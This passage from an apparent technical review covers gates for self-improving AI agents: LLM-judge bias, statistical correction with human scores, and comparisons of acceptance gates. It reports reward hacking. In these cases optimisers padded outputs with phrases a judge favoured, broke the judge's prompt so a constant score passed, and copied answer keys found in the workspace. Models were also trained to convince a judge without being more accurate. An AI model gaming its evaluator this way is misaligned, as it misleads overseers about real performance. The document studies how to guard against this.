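Agreement also depends on the task. In *DeepRepoQA* (2026), which compares systems that answer questions about code, AI judges and people agreed on 88.2% of comparisons. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) used a task that is much harder to mark, asking models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers had preferred. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did best, choosing the preferred proposal in 60% of 92 pairs, and the other models were close to chance. The team estimated that other researchers would match the preferred answers 77% of the time. With so few pairs, each *TASTE* figure could be off by about 10 points.

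Fable 5 erred more often when both proposals in a pair answered the same research question. It scored 69% on the 74 pairs with different questions, which implies that it got only about a quarter of the 18 same-question pairs right. The instructions asked both people and models not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models did so anyway. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points. A gate that relied on such a judge to compare two proposals for the same question would tend to keep the worse one.

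A judge can agree with people very often and still produce a false gain. Suppose it marks 1,000 replies from the current rulebook and 1,000 from the candidate, and agrees with people on 95% of them. If all 100 mistakes are wrong replies from the candidate that the judge passed, the candidate's score is 10 percentage points too high.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) studied this problem in simulations. For marks from 1 to 5, false positives were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a level that researchers usually call almost perfect. One likely reason is that a judge's bias shows up more clearly when its random error is small. For pass-or-fail verdicts, higher kappa reduced the risk, but a judge with a kappa of 0.81 could still give a false positive 37% of the time.

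Arawjo also found the problem in real data. Six AI judges marked 860 essays by students learning English, and their average marks had a kappa of 0.66 with a sample of marks from trained raters. The judges' marks differed significantly between four essay topics (p ≈ 0.0002), but the trained raters' marks for all the essays did not (p = 0.47). The judges had marked one topic 0.15 points too high and another 0.06 points too low, and with 860 essays those errors were enough to make the difference between topics statistically significant.

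### How a proposer finds the judge's mistakes

A biased judge does more damage inside a loop, because the proposer keeps whatever the judge rewards. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on systems that rewrote their own prompts for reviewing contracts and code. One judge, which compared the agent's explanations with a human reviewer's, favoured certain stock phrases, and the optimiser added an instruction to begin every explanation with a preamble full of them. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at finding defects.

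In another run, the system was rewriting the judge's own prompt to bring its marks closer to reference marks, and the optimiser replaced the marking guide with a placeholder. The scoring program could no longer read the judge's output and silently recorded a 3 out of 5 for everything. A constant 3 was closer to the reference marks than the judge's real marks had been, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the gate accepted the change. A person found the mistake later.

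Wahi then tried to improve the judge by rewriting its marking guide. Four rewrites did not help, and Wahi credits the eventual improvement to making the judge write its reasons before its mark. Exact agreement rose from 42.6% in the previous round to 51.9%. The judge matched the reference mark on five more of the 54 code repositories than in that round, but only three more than with the original prompt. A model, moreover, had produced 39 of the 54 reference marks. The change is sensible and easy to make, but this is weak evidence that it works.

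In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained small models on school mathematics and rewarded them for convincing a judge that had no answer key. The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%. A panel of three judges from different model families still accepted 55% of the wrong answers, even though acceptance had to be unanimous. Making the judge commit to its own answer before it used the candidate's worked better, cutting its acceptance of wrong answers from 72% to 1.2%.

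Zhou changed the model's weights instead of its rules and deliberately kept accuracy low by suppressing the model's reasoning, so these figures are weak evidence of how large the effect would be in rule editing. But Zhou's upper limit still applies, and the pass rate can exceed the true success rate by at most the share of wrong answers, because a judge can wrongly accept only those. A support agent that is right 60% of the time could therefore appear to improve by up to 40 percentage points without getting any better.

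A judge that was accurate on last month's rulebook may therefore be wrong about the next candidate, so the check has to use replies from the two versions under test.

### Correcting the gain

The correction needs human scores, or scores from a reliable answer key, on a random part of the test:

1. Freeze both rulebooks, run them on every ticket and have the judge score all the replies.
2. Draw a random sample of the tickets.
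3. Have reviewers score both replies to each sampled ticket, in random order and without knowing which rulebook produced which.
4. For each sampled ticket, take the judge's difference between the two replies and subtract the reviewers' difference. The average is the judge's error on the gain.
5. Subtract that error from the judge's gain on all the tickets.

In symbols, with N tickets in total and n in the sample,

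corrected gain = average judge difference over N − average (judge difference − human difference) over n

This is a case of prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. It combines many automated predictions with a few trusted measurements, and it also works for a single pass rate or a regression coefficient. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) includes a proof that the estimate of a pass rate is unbiased at any sample size. The judge's average error in a random sample is an unbiased estimate of its average error on all the tickets, whatever causes the error, so the company doesn't need to suspect that length is the cause.

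Take the judge that reported +6 points on 1,000 tickets. Reviewers score the replies to 100 of them, and their difference is 5 points lower than the judge's on average, so the corrected gain is +1. The gaps between judge and reviewers have a standard deviation of 0.35. A judge that was too generous to the candidate on 9 of the 100 tickets and too harsh on 4 would produce roughly these figures. The standard error is

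√(0.4²/1,000 + 0.35²/100) = 3.7 points

This formula treats the two averages as independent, but the 100 tickets are among the 1,000. Accounting for the overlap changes the figure slightly, to about 3.6 points if the reviewers' differences vary as much as the judge's. Either way, the 95% lower bound is about −5 points. The gain that looked like a one-in-a-million result is now well within the noise, so the gate should keep the old rulebook.

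The correction can also reveal an improvement that the judge misses. Arawjo simulated a developer who adds about two dozen plain-writing rules to a prompt, which improves the replies by 1.5 points out of 25 but also shortens them. The judge favoured longer replies, so it scored the two versions almost the same (a difference of −0.08 points). It still looked trustworthy because its agreement with human marks was high, at 0.83. With 15 hand-marked examples for each version, the corrected gain was 1.43 points, with a 95% interval from 0.53 to 2.32. The correction changed the verdict in about 63% of repeated simulations, so 15 examples were often too few.

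### How many replies people must score

In the worked example, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the human sample. The judge's part of the standard error is 1.3 points and the reviewers' part is 3.5. To cut the reviewers' part to 1 point, they would have to score (0.35/0.01)² = 1,225 tickets, more than the 1,000 the company has. The company would do better to have people score all 1,000 and ignore the judge.

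The saving from a judge depends on ρ, the correlation between its differences and the reviewers'. Arawjo gives the number of human-scored tickets that the combined data are worth as

n / [1 − ρ²(1 − n/N)]

If the reviewers' differences also have a standard deviation of 0.4, ρ² is 0.38 in the example, and 100 scored tickets give about as much precision as 150 would without the judge. To achieve this gain, the correction has to multiply the judge's scores by a weight between 0 and 1, which the software estimates from the data. If the judge is useless, the weight is near 0 and its scores have almost no effect. A weight of 1 gives the plain correction above.

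For 80% power to detect a true gain of 5 points, with 1,000 tickets scored by the judge, the company would need about this many scored by people:

| Method | Tickets scored by people |
|---|---|
| People only | 400 |
| Plain correction, ρ² = 0.38 | 330 |
| Weighted correction, ρ² = 0.38 | 290 |
| Weighted correction, ρ² = 0.8 | 120 |

Arawjo considers a judge worth using when ρ² is at least 0.4 and not worth the trouble below 0.2. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) cites a more general limit. When the judge is only as accurate as the model it grades, a correction can at best halve the number of human labels needed. Self-improving systems often use the same model as agent and judge, so this limit commonly applies to them.

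Arawjo recommends at least 30 human-scored examples per version and doesn't report corrected statistics for fewer than 15. These minimums keep the method valid but don't give it much statistical power. With 30 tickets, the standard error in the example would be more than 6 points.

If the judge and reviewers agree on every sampled ticket, the formula gives the judge an error rate of zero. But even after thirty agreements, the judge could still be wrong on almost one ticket in ten. Arawjo suggests adding two invented items for each version, one with an error in each direction, so that the calculation includes some uncertainty.

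The sample also has to stay separate from any work on the judge. If the developer adjusts the judge's prompt after reading the sampled tickets, the judge will do better on those tickets than on the rest, and the correction will be too small. McNemar's test does not apply to corrected scores, because they are not simple wins and losses. Arawjo's software uses a corrected paired t-test for right-or-wrong scores.

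### Random checks and targeted checks

Because reviewers' time is limited, a company might skip routine tickets and check those on which two judges disagree, or those where the candidate's reply is much longer. Targeted checks find more mistakes, but the unweighted average error on the checked tickets is not an estimate of the judge's overall error.

Suppose a more accurate judge also reports a gain of 6 points on 1,000 tickets, and 200 of the candidate's replies are much longer than before. The judge overrates the candidate on 40 of those 200 tickets and on 10 of the other 800, so it overstates the gain by 5 points. Reviewers check 50 tickets from each group and find about ten errors in the first and one or none in the second. Averaging the two error rates without weighting them by group size gives about 10.6 points, and subtracting that from the reported gain would give a loss of almost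 5 points.

The remedy is to weight each checked ticket by one divided by its chance of selection. A ticket from the first group had a 1 in 4 chance, so it counts as 4, while one from the second had a 1 in 16 chance and counts as 16. On average this gives 40 + 10 = 50 errors in 1,000 tickets, or 5 points, which is correct. The standard error from the human sample is 1.7 points, compared with 2.2 for 100 tickets drawn purely at random, so targeting made the estimate more precise.

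*Active Statistical Inference* (2024) develops a general version of this idea. Its method reduces to prediction-powered inference when every example has the same chance of selection. According to *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (2026), the best way to estimate an average is to make each example's chance of selection proportional to the expected size of the judge's error on it. Every ticket needs some chance of selection, and the company has to record that chance before the draw. If a reviewer just picks tickets that look suspicious, there is no such record, and the company can't correct the estimate by weighting.

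Checks based on disagreement also miss mistakes that all the judges share. Zhou's unanimous panel accepted more than half of the wrong answers, and a reviewer who looked only at split verdicts would have seen none of those errors.

Targeted checks work well as a veto. If a rule change makes the agent skip an identity check in one confirmed case, the company can reject the change without estimating an average. It is sensible to estimate the size of the gain from a random or properly weighted sample and to use a fixed list of dangerous cases for the veto. Hu and Tang apply a random check to whole runs, using 64 unused examples to correct each run's reported gain.

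Wahi plants cases that no honest agent can pass, and a perfect score on a set containing one now triggers an investigation. The idea came from a contract case whose faulty answer key required the agent to flag a full stop as a serious violation. Some agents passed it because they had found answer keys stored in their workspace and copied them, which is one more reason to keep the evaluator out of the system's reach. They scored 100%, compared with 68.1% when Wahi removed the files.

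### When reviewers or answer keys are wrong

The correction adjusts the judge's gain to match the reviewers' scores, so it is only as accurate as those scores. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) warns that people may struggle to assess long or complex outputs. In the study by Baig and colleagues, researchers who independently compared proposals agreed with each other only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

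Random mistakes by reviewers shrink the measured gain. If reviewers misjudge 10% of good replies and 10% of bad ones, a true gain of 5 points will look like 4, because the gain is multiplied by 1 − 2 × 0.10. The company can estimate this error rate by showing reviewers some replies twice without telling them. A reviewer who makes independent mistakes 10% of the time will contradict themselves on about 18% of the repeats.

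Biases that the reviewers share with the judge are worse. If both favour long replies, the reviewers will confirm part of the judge's false gain, and the correction won't remove that part. Checking facts, such as whether the customer was entitled to the refund, guards against this better than asking reviewers for their opinions.

Baig and colleagues raised agreement from 53% to 68% by having researchers discuss their disagreements in pairs and then keeping only the judgements they were strongly confident in. A spot check can use the same kind of discussion, but it shouldn't drop the tickets on which reviewers feel unsure. That would turn a random sample into a sample of easy tickets, and the judge may make most of its mistakes on the hard ones.

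Careful review is slow. The researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and another hour to discuss them, or about 10 minutes per proposal. At that pace, 100 pairs would take each reviewer more than 30 hours. Support replies are much quicker to read, but reviewers still get tired, and their standards can drift during a long session. If they scored all the old rulebook's replies first, that drift would look like a difference between rulebooks. Scoring both replies to a ticket together spreads the drift evenly across the two rulebooks, and short sessions reduce it.

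An answer key can reject correct answers. One of Wahi's keys required the agent's quotation from a contract to share at least half of its words with the passage a reviewer had marked. Agents that quoted only the important sentence failed, though people considered them right. In another case, a fault in the import program recorded a clause as acceptable when the reviewer had written that it was not. The optimiser then deleted correct tax rules from the prompt because following them now counted as a mistake. A spot check of answers that fail the key would catch both faults.

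A key may also cover only one side of the task. Jiang and colleagues tested a prompt change that was meant to stop their support assistant from asking users unnecessary questions. They ran the old prompt again for comparison and counted two opposite faults over 288 questions:

| Model | Asked a clarifying question, old and new prompt | Failed to ask when it should have, old and new prompt |
|---|---|---|
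| Claude Opus 4.8 | 128 and 101 | 4 and 9 |
| GPT-5.6 | 68 and 37 | 17 and 24 |

A gate that used only the first count would have accepted the change immediately. Jiang and colleagues left the trade-off to experts because counting cannot determine how many missed questions matter as much as one unnecessary question.

### A support system with expert approval

AskALCF, the support system of Jiang and colleagues, uses several of these checks. Its diagnostic part decides why an answer failed, for example because the documentation lacked the information or the search missed it. Three scientists labelled 150 answers from 150 support sessions with the correct cause, and a fourth settled disagreements. The team froze these labelled answers as the reference and used 98 for designing changes and 52 for evaluation, with no session in both groups. A digital fingerprint reveals any later edit to the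 labels.

A person proposed each change and named its target and control cases in advance. The three changes that the team accepted raised agreement with the experts as follows:

| Accepted change | Design cases (98) | Evaluation cases (52) | All (150) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73 | 35 | 108 |
| An AI judge may overrule the program's fixed rules in seven kinds of case | 80 | 37 | 117 |
| Better tests for missing information and clarifying questions | 81 | 39 | 120 |
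| Stricter rules on clarifying questions | 83 | 40 | 123 |

The first change is the most convincing. It fixed nine cases and broke none, which would happen by chance about once in 500 tries. It also reused stored verdicts, so run-to-run variation did not affect the result. The other two changes added only three cases each, which is too few to be statistically significant. A harmless rewording of a prompt had changed more cases than that.

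Most of the nine rejected changes were meant to alter the AI judge's conclusions without giving it new evidence. The judge's stated confidence also helped little, because it was often highest when the judge and the program already agreed. The team withdrew one later revision after agreement on the evaluation cases fell from 72% to 66%, so those cases seem to have influenced at least one decision.

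The reference has weaknesses too. About two-thirds of the labels come from a single expert. The team also chose the sessions to cover different kinds of failure rather than sampling uniformly at random, so they warn that the accuracy figure doesn't apply to the other 2,024 answers in the log.

People make the final decisions. Reviewers see the evidence, the rule that fired and the AI judge's separate opinion before they accept or correct a diagnosis. If they don't answer, the system records the case as uncertain, not as agreement. Support staff approve every reply to a ticket before it goes out. The system can draft changes to the documentation but cannot install them without approval from the people responsible for those files. No such change had passed that review when Jiang and colleagues published their results, so it is not known how many bad changes the reviewers would catch or how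 long approval would take.

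## What the gates cost in slower improvement

A gate that blocks bad changes also delays good ones. It uses extra agent runs and reviewers' time, and while it collects evidence, customers keep running into the old rulebook's mistakes. It also rejects some real improvements, which prevents any later changes that would have built on them.

Suppose the support agent handles 100 tickets a day. If the gate rejects a line that would raise the resolution rate by 5 points, and the proposer takes 30 days to find another as good, the agent fails on about 150 tickets that it could have resolved. If the gate instead accepts a line that lowers the rate by 2 points, and the company removes it after 30 days, the agent fails on about 60 more tickets than it would have without the line. On these numbers the missed improvement does more harm, although a bad edit to the identity checks could be far worse than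 either.

### What each kind of evidence costs

The first four rows below show what is needed to detect a true gain of 5 points with 80% power when 13% of outcomes differ. The other rows use the earlier examples and assume a reviewer needs three minutes to score both replies to a ticket.

| Method | Evidence needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One planned paired test | 315 stored tickets | 630 agent runs |
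| Paired test, tenth attempt under Wu and colleagues' error budget | 880 stored tickets | 1,760 agent runs |
| Different tickets for each version | 1,160 tickets per version | 2,320 agent runs |
| Paired test with a Hoeffding bound | 7,200 stored tickets are sufficient | 14,400 agent runs |
| At least 30 uses of a rule that fires on 4% of tickets | 750 live tickets | About a week |
| Switching such a rule on and off at random | 3,100 live tickets | A month |
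| People score every reply | 400 tickets | 20 hours of review |
| AI judge corrected by people (ρ² = 0.38) | 290 tickets scored by people, 1,000 by the judge | 14.5 hours of review |

The use count doesn't measure improvement, and although it looks quick, a rule that fires once in 2,000 tickets would take 600 days to reach 30 uses. The random switch does measure improvement, but 3,100 tickets are enough to detect only a large one, from 60% to 80% on the tickets where the rule fires.

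Correcting for a biased evaluator can slow improvement much more than this. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) simulates a gate that calibrates its evaluator separately for each candidate. The gate accepted 53% to 76% of the beneficial candidates with 5,000 observations per sample, and all of them with 20,000, but the simulated effects were chosen to be easy to tell apart.

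### Five gates on the same tasks

Gao and colleagues compared their gate, TRUST, with greedy acceptance, PACE and two forms of the Statistical Gödel Machine, one with a Bernstein bound and one with a Hoeffding bound. The agents ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash or Qwen-3.8-Flash and worked on HotpotQA, DROP (reading questions that often need counting or arithmetic) and APPS (programming problems).

Each run had 30 rounds, and each setting had five runs with different random seeds. In every round the proposer wrote three candidates, and the one that did best on 20 examples from the previous round went to the gate. The gate could test it on up to 40 examples from a pool of 200. Another 300 examples, which played no part in any decision, gave these final gains in percentage points:

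| Task and model | Greedy | PACE | Bernstein | Hoeffding | TRUST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, DeepSeek | 7.9 | 10.2 | 0 | 0 | 11.6 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen | 20.7 | 26.4 | 0 | 5.8 | 27.7 |
| DROP, DeepSeek | 36.2 | 29.7 | 0 | 0 | 31.5 |
| DROP, Qwen | 15.2 | 13.2 | 0 | 0 | 17.2 |
| APPS, DeepSeek | 33.9 | 28.7 | 0 | 0 | 34.6 |
| APPS, Qwen | 28.0 | 26.2 | 0 | 10.8 | 26.5 |

Averages over the six settings were:

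| Gate | Final gain | Accepted changes that didn't improve the test score | Improving candidates accepted | Largest drop during a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 23.6 points | 45.6% | 50.6% | 5.0 points |
| PACE | 22.4 points | 1.1% | 8.4% | 0.01 points |
| Bernstein | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Hoeffding | 2.8 points | 0% | 0.6% | 0 |
| TRUST | 24.8 points | 2.8% | 14.3% | 0.05 points |

The Bernstein gate accepted no changes in 30 runs, and the Hoeffding gate accepted three. Their error budget was generous, at 50% for a whole run, but 40 examples are far too few for these bounds. By the formula for paired differences, the Hoeffding gate required a measured gain of 32 points in the first round and 52 in the last. These results show the effect of using such a gate with too little data, and they give little evidence of how the same gate would perform with thousands of examples.

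TRUST finished 1.2 points ahead of greedy acceptance on average but trailed it in two of the six settings. If the runs are independent, the average difference has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so this lead could easily be luck. The difference in stability is much clearer. Greedy runs lost between 3.4 and 8.5 points at their worst, depending on the setting, while TRUST's average drop never exceeded 0.3.

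One greedy run on APPS shows how such a drop happens. In round 17, the proposer changed the agent's stopping rule so that it finished once its program seemed to pass the first example in the problem. On the 40 validation problems, four scores rose, two fell and 34 stayed the same. The average rose from 60.5% to 64.5%, and the gate accepted the change. On the 300 test problems, the average fell from 75.1% to 67.0%. McNemar's exact test on four wins and two losses gives p = 0.34, so a gate using that test would have rejected the change.

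The experiment suited the stricter gates because Gao and colleagues planted obvious weaknesses in the initial agent. On HotpotQA, for instance, it was told to answer with the first title in the text and ignore everything else. Removing a fault like that can improve results enough to pass even PACE, which requires at least eight more wins than losses. A gate that accepts a few large repairs will therefore do well here, even if it rejects most smaller improvements.

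TRUST's results also depend on how large a loss it tolerates. Its formal guarantee in these runs covered only changes that lose 10 points or more. Gao and colleagues varied that tolerance on HotpotQA with DeepSeek:

| Tolerated loss | Final gain | Accepted changes that didn't improve the test score | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 5 points | 4.9 points | 0% | 0 |
| 10 points | 11.6 points | 10% | 0.02 points |
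| 15 points | 11.6 points | 58% | 5.3 points |

With zero tolerance, TRUST accepted no changes. PACE also allows no loss, but it gained 10.2 points in the same setting. TRUST's error budget makes its early tests stricter than PACE's, and the 10-point tolerance more than offsets this. Gao and colleagues don't give a method for finding the best tolerance on a new task.

### Gates that did not beat greedy acceptance

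Hu and Tang got a less encouraging result when they had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for three tasks: TREC (sorting questions into 50 types), Banking77 (sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types) and GSM8K. Most rewrites after the first were harmful. Using a stronger model to propose the rewrites barely helped, since only 9 to 20% of the later ones by a 14-billion-parameter model were improvements.

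They then ran a study whose design and hypotheses they had fixed in writing beforehand. It covered four combinations of model and task, with eight runs for each gate and size of selection set. The proposer wrote four rewrites in each round, and each run used the same selection set throughout. The study included greedy acceptance, McNemar's test at the 5% level, and two other gates. Select-then-confirm picks the best rewrite on half of the selection set and accepts it only if it also beats the incumbent on the other half. The Bayes gate adjusts its strictness based on how much the changes in an earlier pilot run helped or hurt.

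Average held-out gains, in points, were:

| Gate and number of selection examples | TREC, 1.5B model | TREC, 7B model | Banking77, 1.5B model | GSM8K, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, 16 | 13.7 | 14.0 | −0.6 | 1.5 |
| McNemar, 16 | 6.3 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Select-then-confirm, 16 | 15.8 | 7.6 | −2.3 | 1.1 |
| Bayes, 16 | 12.4 | 11.5 | 0.5 | −4.3 |
| Greedy, 64 | 18.5 | 19.8 | 0.0 | −1.1 |
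| McNemar, 64 | 14.6 | 13.6 | −0.2 | 2.7 |
| Select-then-confirm, 64 | 17.7 | 15.9 | −1.1 | 1.9 |
| Bayes, 64 | 20.2 | 15.8 | −1.7 | −1.9 |
| Greedy, 256 | 24.2 | 20.4 | −0.5 | 3.1 |

McNemar's test could rarely accept a change with only 16 examples. It needs at least five wins if there are no losses, a measured gain of 31 points. With one loss it needs seven wins, a gain of 38 points. It accepted three changes over 32 runs. Greedy acceptance made 69 changes in the same number of runs. Although 19 of them lowered held-out accuracy, it finished far ahead on TREC because the others included large improvements.

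The other two gates did no better overall than greedy acceptance. With 16 examples, the Bayes gate finished an average of 2.1 points below greedy acceptance (95% interval: 4.3 below to 0.1 above). Select-then-confirm finished 1.6 points below, which could be chance. With 64 examples, greedy acceptance again had the highest average over the four columns, though it did not lead in every column.

The gates helped with single decisions. In a separate, exploratory analysis, Hu and Tang drew a new selection set for every decision and measured the effect on held-out accuracy. With 16 examples, the average greedy decision lowered accuracy by 0.47 points. PACE raised it by 0.02 points, McNemar's test by 0.06, and the Bayes gate by 0.28. The Bayes gate did better mainly by accepting fewer changes (8%, compared with 44%), and more than half of the changes it accepted were still harmful.

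Hu and Tang suggest that reusing the selection set may accidentally make greedy acceptance stricter, an effect they call lock-in. Suppose a rulebook's true success rate is 60%, but it scored 70% on the selection set through luck. A new version with a true rate of 65% may well score below 70% on the same examples, so the gate rejects it along with most of the harmful versions. When Hu and Tang drew a new selection set in every round, greedy acceptance made 33 changes over three runs instead of 16, and the final gain fell from 21.3 to 14.4 points. The explanation is plausible but unproven, because this result comes from a few runs in one setting, where the proposer also produced fewer valid rewrites.

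### What a larger selection set buys

Going from 16 to 256 examples raised greedy acceptance's gain on TREC by 10.5 points for the smaller model and 6.4 for the larger one, but required sixteen times as much evaluation. For the larger model, 64 examples were enough to get nearly all of that increase. Using 256 examples made no clear difference on the other two tasks, where no gate led to much improvement.

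Gating did make the reported gains far more accurate. Small selection sets had badly inflated the scores of the greedy runs, and Hu and Tang found the same problem in two existing prompt optimisers, GEPA and MIPROv2. GEPA rewrites instructions after analysing failures, while MIPROv2 searches a fixed list of proposed instructions. Both return the version with the best validation score. The table compares the gain on that score with the gain on 600 held-out examples. The last two rows show greedy runs in which Qwen3.5-4B rewrote an already competent instruction.

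| Method and task | Reported gain, 16 examples | Real gain, 16 examples | Reported gain, 256 examples | Real gain, 256 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 45.0 | 18.5 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 22.5 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| Competent start, TREC | 14.8 | −1.5 | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| Competent start, Banking77 | 11.7 | 0.2 | 3.6 | 2.0 |

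GEPA's real gain did not grow with the validation set. All its runs in the table had the same budget of 2,250 evaluations, so a small set left room for far more search. GEPA built up an average of 91 candidate programs with 16 validation examples and nine with 256. MIPROv2 searched almost the same list of instructions at both set sizes, so the larger set mainly helped it choose among them, and its gain on TREC doubled.

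Scoring the first and last versions on examples that the run never used is a less compute-intensive way to get an unbiased estimate of the improvement. With 64 such examples, this audit takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number that a run with 16 selection examples uses on its candidates. In Hu and Tang's runs of that size, the audit removed an average overstatement of 10.8 points and cut the typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points. That error is still almost as large as the average real gain of 6.2 points, so an audit of this size can expose a badly inflated claim but can't confirm a modest improvement.

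### Why the studies disagree

SAGE, the gate by Wang and colleagues, finished 8.7 points above greedy acceptance. TRUST finished about level with greedy acceptance, and the gates that Hu and Tang tested finished level with it or behind it. The experiments differ in several ways that could explain the different results.

Strict gates slow improvement most when the selection set is small. *ScienceClaw* (2026), a benchmark for scientific agents, uses a gate that requires a minimum number of test episodes to improve. Suppose a change affects two episodes and both must improve. A worthless change that, through noise, improves each episode 10% of the time and worsens it 10% of the time would pass 1% of the time, compared with 17% under greedy acceptance. But a good change that improves each episode 40% of the time and worsens it 10% of the time would pass only 16% of the time, compared with 56%.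 If the gate requires three improvements and only two episodes are affected, no change can pass.

With thousands of examples, a strict gate can sacrifice almost no accuracy. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) reused sets of 2,000 or 10,000 examples while a model edited a program that classifies types of forest. The model was told only whether the gate had accepted each change, and the gate divided its error budget among all possible sequences of decisions. None of the changes it accepted were false commits, compared with up to 20.7% under other methods, and its final accuracy was within 0.04 points of the best.

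Their formula for the smallest gain that such a gate can reliably detect is √(2dL/n), where d is the discordant share, n is the number of examples, and L grows as each test's share of the error budget shrinks. Suppose the error budget is 5%, each round has eight candidates, and d is 13%, as for the refund line. In round 100, after five acceptances, the smallest detectable gain would be about 3.5 points with 10,000 examples and about 25 points with 200.

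The starting point also matters, because a one-sentence instruction or a planted fault leaves room for gains that almost any gate will detect. Qwen3.5-4B got about all of its final gain from the first round when it started from one sentence, but only 5% of its rewrites on TREC were improvements when it started from a competent instruction. PACE looked best in a similar situation, when ZayxShawn's small models had hardly any improvements left to find.

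Random variation in answers adds noise, which hurts greedy acceptance. That PACE experiment let the agent vary its wording, while Gao and colleagues and Hu and Tang used settings that remove most of this randomness. Even so, in Hu and Tang's study, up to 9.8% of the GSM8K answers to one unchanged instruction differed between runs.

A plain greedy gate may be enough when its examples are separate from those the proposer learns from. *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Vuong, 2026) tested a method that returned new instructions only if they scored strictly higher on separate examples. Success on household tasks rose from 64.6% to 69.3%, and on three other benchmarks the agent was never significantly worse than before. A method without a gate reached 70.7% on the household tasks but cut the score on a shopping benchmark from 0.43 to 0.14. When Nguyen and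 colleagues removed the separate examples from their method, it scored 100% on the examples it had learned from but 33 points lower on the test.

The studies also measure success differently. Some count bad acceptances, which favours a gate that accepts nothing, while others use the final score, which favours a gate that accepts riskier changes. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) reports this trade-off, with a conservative gate that did little harm but gained much less. SAGE had another advantage because Wang and colleagues tuned its settings, and one setting makes it the same as the ordinary greedy gate. A tuned SAGE is therefore unlikely to score far below the greedy gate.

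### Matching strictness to the proposer

A significance level of 5% is a convention, and it takes no account of how good the proposer is. Hu and Tang derive a threshold that does. Suppose the true effects of proposed changes average μ and have a standard deviation of s, and the test adds noise with a standard deviation of e. If both are normally distributed, the best estimate of a change's true effect lies between μ and the measured gain m:

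estimate = μ + (m − μ) × s²/(s² + e²)

Accepting a change raises the expected score when this estimate is above zero. Solving for m gives the Bayes threshold:

m > −μe²/s²

If the average effect of a change, μ, is zero, greedy acceptance is the best rule. If most changes are harmful, μ is negative and the threshold rises. If changes usually help, the threshold falls below zero, so the company should accept even a change that scored slightly lower than the current rules.

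For the support agent's 200 tickets, e is about 2.5 points. If changes lose 2 points on average and s is 3 points, the threshold is 2 × 6.25/9 = 1.4 points, or a net gain of three tickets. With the refund line's 26 discordant pairs, McNemar's test would require a net gain of ten tickets.

The next table uses μ and s from Hu and Tang's pilot runs with the 1.5B model and assumes that 13% of outcomes differ. The last row is the normal approximation to a 5% test.

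| Proposals | μ and s, in points | Threshold, 16 examples | Threshold, 64 examples | Threshold, 256 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, first round | 5.6 and 8.6 | −6.2 | −1.5 | −0.4 |
| TREC, later rounds | −9.4 and 7.1 | 15.2 | 3.8 | 0.9 |
| Banking77, later rounds | −4.6 and 5.1 | 14.4 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| GSM8K, later rounds | −2.8 and 7.6 | 3.9 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 5% test, any proposals | – | 14.8 | 7.4 | 3.7 |

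Quadrupling the number of examples divides the Bayes threshold by four but only halves the threshold of the 5% test. So with 256 examples, greedy acceptance is close to the best rule even for a poor proposer, and a 5% test rejects many beneficial changes.

The formula weights a point lost the same as a point gained, and it covers only one candidate tested on fresh examples. Hu and Tang's actual gate also adjusts for several candidates that share the incumbent's error and requires a positive measured gain. It needs a pilot run, and a poor pilot can make its decisions worse. On GSM8K, where the pilot was a single run, the gate finished 5.7 points below greedy acceptance. In the single-decision analysis, the gate still worked fairly well with a pilot on the same task using a different model, but it was no better than McNemar's test with a pilot from another task.

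### When to pay for a stricter gate

A simpler calculation needs only rough guesses. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) shows that a gate improves the system on average exactly when the gains it accepts outweigh the losses. If a share π of proposals help, the expected change per proposal is

π × (acceptance rate for good changes) × (average gain) − (1 − π) × (acceptance rate for bad changes) × (average loss)

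Suppose good changes to the support rulebook gain 5 points and the rest lose 2. With 200 tickets and 26 discordant pairs, greedy acceptance lets in 97% of the good changes and 16% of the bad ones. McNemar's test at the 5% level lets in 59% and 0.5%. The expected change per proposal, in points, is then:

| Share of proposals that help | Greedy acceptance | McNemar's test |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.06 | +0.14 |
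| 15% | +0.46 | +0.44 |
| 30% | +1.23 | +0.88 |

Greedy acceptance is the better choice here when more than about 14% of proposals help. This is usually the case with a new rulebook, where the first edits fix obvious faults and the company can easily undo a mistake. The separate selection set and the final audit are still worth keeping.

When improvements get smaller and test runs take little compute, the next step is to enlarge the selection set. A larger set lets the gate accept more good changes and fewer bad ones, whereas a stricter threshold on the same examples rejects more of both. When runs take a lot of compute and the proposer is still producing good changes, further search may help more than greater precision in the scores, as it seems to have done for GEPA.

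A strict gate makes sense for a mature rulebook, where few proposals help, or for rules where one bad edit could do serious harm. It matters most when the measured gain is small. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, studied updates to ordinary prediction models across five datasets. Among updates with a measured gain of half a point or less, 38 to 64% failed to improve the model on new data, compared with at most 4% of those with a gain above 2 points.

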